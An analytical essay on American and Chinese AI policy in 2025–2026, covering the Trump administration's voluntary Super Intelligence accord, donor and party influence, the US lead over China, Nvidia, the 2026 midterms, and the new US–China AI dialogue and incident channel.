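Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue his talks with China about AI but found them uninterested. By May 2026, American officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which attributes the reversal to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump still did not support binding rules. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

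Sixteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI in general, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is then to check the same controls, and an independent board committee is to oversee everyone involved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord adds no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

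The outside audit resembles the one Illinois will require from 2028, but companies face no penalty for skipping it. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so Nvidia and Meta could sign it just after their chief executives had rejected a coordinated slowdown. The companies did follow up in early December, promising to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

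### Party, advisers or donors?

A change of party explains the revocation well. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, six months before Trump did so. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day as the revocation, so the shock it caused the following week can't have been the reason.

Party explains less after that. Nearly every Republican senator voted against the preemption that Trump wanted, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed his own AI bill of rights. The president and the congressional majority were the same during the hostility of 2025 and the turn towards talks and voluntary reviews in 2026. Mythos explains that turn better, and it has little to do with party or with the American lead.

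Trump's advisers clearly disagreed. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that Trump's new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". This division could explain why the administration warned other governments off regulation in one year and discussed incident channels in the next. The explanation is hard to test because outsiders mostly infer which faction won from the policy itself. The departure of David Sacks, the adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, provides one small test. He was a former White House official by September 2026, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, and Trump still rejected both a slowdown and mandatory rules.

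Donors had ample opportunity to influence Trump. Over the 2026 election cycle, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Trump's actions on AI were close to what these three men wanted, but people also give money to politicians who already agree with them. The largest donor, Elon Musk, wanted something else. He spent more than $445 million on the election, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, which Trump dismissed. Musk has many other interests in Washington and may not have pressed this one, so his case shows only that being the largest donor wasn't enough to determine Trump's position.

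### How long does a lead last?

American officials most often cite fear of China as their reason for avoiding rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win the AI race and plans to restore order afterwards. Abiri argues that if every country reasons this way, all of them end up with weaker rules and more danger. In Abiri's view, the idea survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like a simple story.

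The article quotes many people making the argument. Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the political group Brockman helped to found, also talks about winning the race against China.

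But fear of China has been used to argue both for and against restraint. In his farewell address of January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he also asked for safeguards. That March, Anthropic cited Chinese progress when it advised the White House to build up the government's ability to test powerful models. OpenAI cited it when seeking relief from state laws, but later asked for mandatory federal rules. Biden and Trump both feared losing to China, so that fear can't explain why Biden imposed a reporting duty and Trump revoked it.

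Abiri's strongest argument is that giving up rules for speed makes sense only if the speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed developers noticeably, and arriving first makes a country safer even when nobody has checked what it built. Abiri tests the first assumption with figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

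These percentages are less meaningful than they look, because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would roughly halve both percentages without changing any prediction about which answer people prefer, since those predictions depend only on the difference in points. At ratings typical of the time, the first gap implies that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 65% of comparisons, and the second in about 53%, so the models did converge. Abiri also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but the best models were by then scoring near the maximum and had little room to pull ahead.

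The gap did not keep narrowing after the period Abiri's figures cover. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model went from 3 points behind in March 2025 to 8 points behind in June 2026, though Kimi K3 came close to the American models again a month later. Abiri is therefore right that the lead is a matter of months, but a reader who takes the figures to mean that it was about to disappear would be wrong.

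A supporter of racing could reply that a country doesn't need a permanent lead if it can keep renewing a short one, as American developers did for the whole period. A lead of a few months can also be useful. Mythos, for example, gave defenders time to repair software before anyone else had a comparable model.

That reply doesn't justify giving up most rules. At 14 points a year, a test that delayed every American release by a month would shrink an 8-point lead by a little over 1 point. A disclosure law like SB 53 doesn't delay releases, so it would have almost no effect on the lead. The case for speed is strongest against a long pause by one country alone, and Biden's order required nothing like that.

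### Is Washington protecting Nvidia?

If the federal government were protecting its leading developers as national champions, we would expect it to give them roughly what they asked for. It did so in 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted relief from state laws and Trump tried to provide it with his December order. By September 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for compulsory federal rules, and Trump refused. A government can resist a rule to protect a company that doesn't want protection, perhaps because officials think they understand the national interest better than the company does, but this doesn't fit the usual idea of a national champion.

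The description fits Nvidia much better. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over a relationship that had raised counter-intelligence concerns about China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Presidents rarely intervene in who runs a private company. The administration had also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

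Those sales are also the best evidence for judging how much fear of China drives American policy. A government that cared only about staying ahead would not sell its competitor any advanced chips, since computing power is one of the few advantages that Chinese developers can't easily copy. When Nvidia's sales conflicted with the American lead, the administration compromised by approving some chips and holding back the best. The administration's defenders argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is possible, but the argument also serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

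Nvidia's status as a national champion can't explain the change in policy between presidents, because it was already the dominant chipmaker under Biden, whose administration tightened controls on chip exports as late as December 2024. The company's support also seems to come more from one president than from the US government as a whole. Democrats in Congress have opened an investigation into the sales that the Commerce Department approved, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), and members of both parties want stricter export rules in the year-end defence bill.

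### What did the midterms change?

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Their leaders plan bills on independent testing, liability for harm and data centres' electricity use, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The election did not change America's position relative to China, so any change in its policy that follows will be a further sign that domestic politics matters more than relative position.

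A law seems unlikely soon because Democrats lack the votes to override a veto on their own. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 senators just to reach a vote in the Senate, four more than Democrats have.

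| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly support an AI safety bill, because some already have sponsors from both parties. Winning the support of eleven would probably take a disaster, or a president who no longer cared about the issue. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules.

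The election mainly changed what Congress can block. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) reports that the White House had asked Congress earlier in the year for a national framework that would displace many state laws. Most Democratic proposals would leave stricter state laws in place, so preemption by Congress is now far less likely, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Committee chairs will also be able to make executives testify. Trump's executive orders remain in force, including the one that created the task force to challenge state laws.

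It is less clear that voters asked for restraint on frontier models. In one exit poll, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about data centres raising electricity bills may have no opinion on testing AI models for biological weapons risks. The election records of the two AI funding groups are also weak evidence. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by the pro-regulation Public First won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

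### What a trailing state wants

The *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". If relative position explained China's stance, China should have welcomed the essay, just as a trailing company should welcome a cap on the leaders because it gives the company time to catch up.

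Besides proposing a cap, the essay asked the American government not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A rough calculation shows how much these measures matter. Suppose that China starts 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index and that both countries normally gain 14 points a year. The reduced rates of gain used here are invented.

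| Over one year | American gain | Chinese gain | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Only American developers slow down | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Both slow down equally | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Americans slow down and chip controls tighten | 7 | 5 | 10 |

A Chinese government that cared only about its position would want the second row and reject the fourth. The third would also serve it poorly, because the gap stays at 8 points while each point takes twice as long to make up. Amodei's plan leaves an agreement with China until last, so the Chinese government could easily see the plan as the fourth row followed by the third.

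China's record before the essay is similar. In 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to export controls, according to people who attended. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, a limit that applied to both and left neither further behind.

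China's own proposals also would not limit how capable a model may become. On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and his government issued an action plan for governing AI globally. The plan supports common safety standards, open-source development and help for poorer countries, and would give China a leading role in writing the standards. China therefore seems to favour restraint that wouldn't keep it behind the United States, although its officials may also have sincerely doubted that runaway AI was a serious danger, at least until Mythos.

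Relative position explains less about what China does at home. Its binding rules of July 2023 on generative AI services require security assessments, registration of algorithms and content that reflects "core socialist values". A state interested only in catching up would hardly have burdened its developers with these requirements, which exist because the Communist Party wants to control what people read. The desire to catch up probably does explain why officials dropped the draft's general requirement to obtain a licence first, a change that scholars cited by Abiri see as an effort to help Chinese companies compete.

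### Why China backs open weights

Many of China's best-known developers publish model weights, which gives the government a second reason to resist foreign restraint. A global rule that developers must be able to monitor or withdraw their models would hurt these companies far more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. China's representative at the 2023 British safety summit asked for open-source AI to be widely available, and the 2025 action plan took the same position.

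Open weights also make the offer to poorer countries credible. A government that can't afford a frontier model can download a Chinese one and run it without depending on an American company. The 2023 rules don't prevent this because they cover services offered to the public in China, so a developer can censor its chatbot there and still publish weights that anyone abroad can modify.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, linked Amodei's stance to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, CoinGape reported. That pressure is real, but Amodei's worries predate those models. China's stance may also be self-interested, since publishing weights is a sensible strategy for companies that trail. We can't tell whether its government values openness itself or only its current benefits to China. We could test this if a Chinese developer took the lead and then kept its weights private.

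### One agreement, two names

Despite the *Global Times* editorial, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed less than two weeks later, at their September 2026 summit in Washington, to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Otherwise the two accounts are almost identical, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

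The agreement doesn't require either country to weaken its position, which is probably why both accepted it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought it might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Abiri had made a similar complaint about the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, whose only firm commitment was to meet again.

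The talks have since become a little more specific. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) gives the same account. Both say the governments were still setting up the alert channel.

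For the channel to work, each government first has to learn about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. Biden's order required companies to report safety test results but not incidents, and Trump revoked it. State laws such as SB 53 do require incident reports, but Trump's task force was created to challenge laws of this kind.
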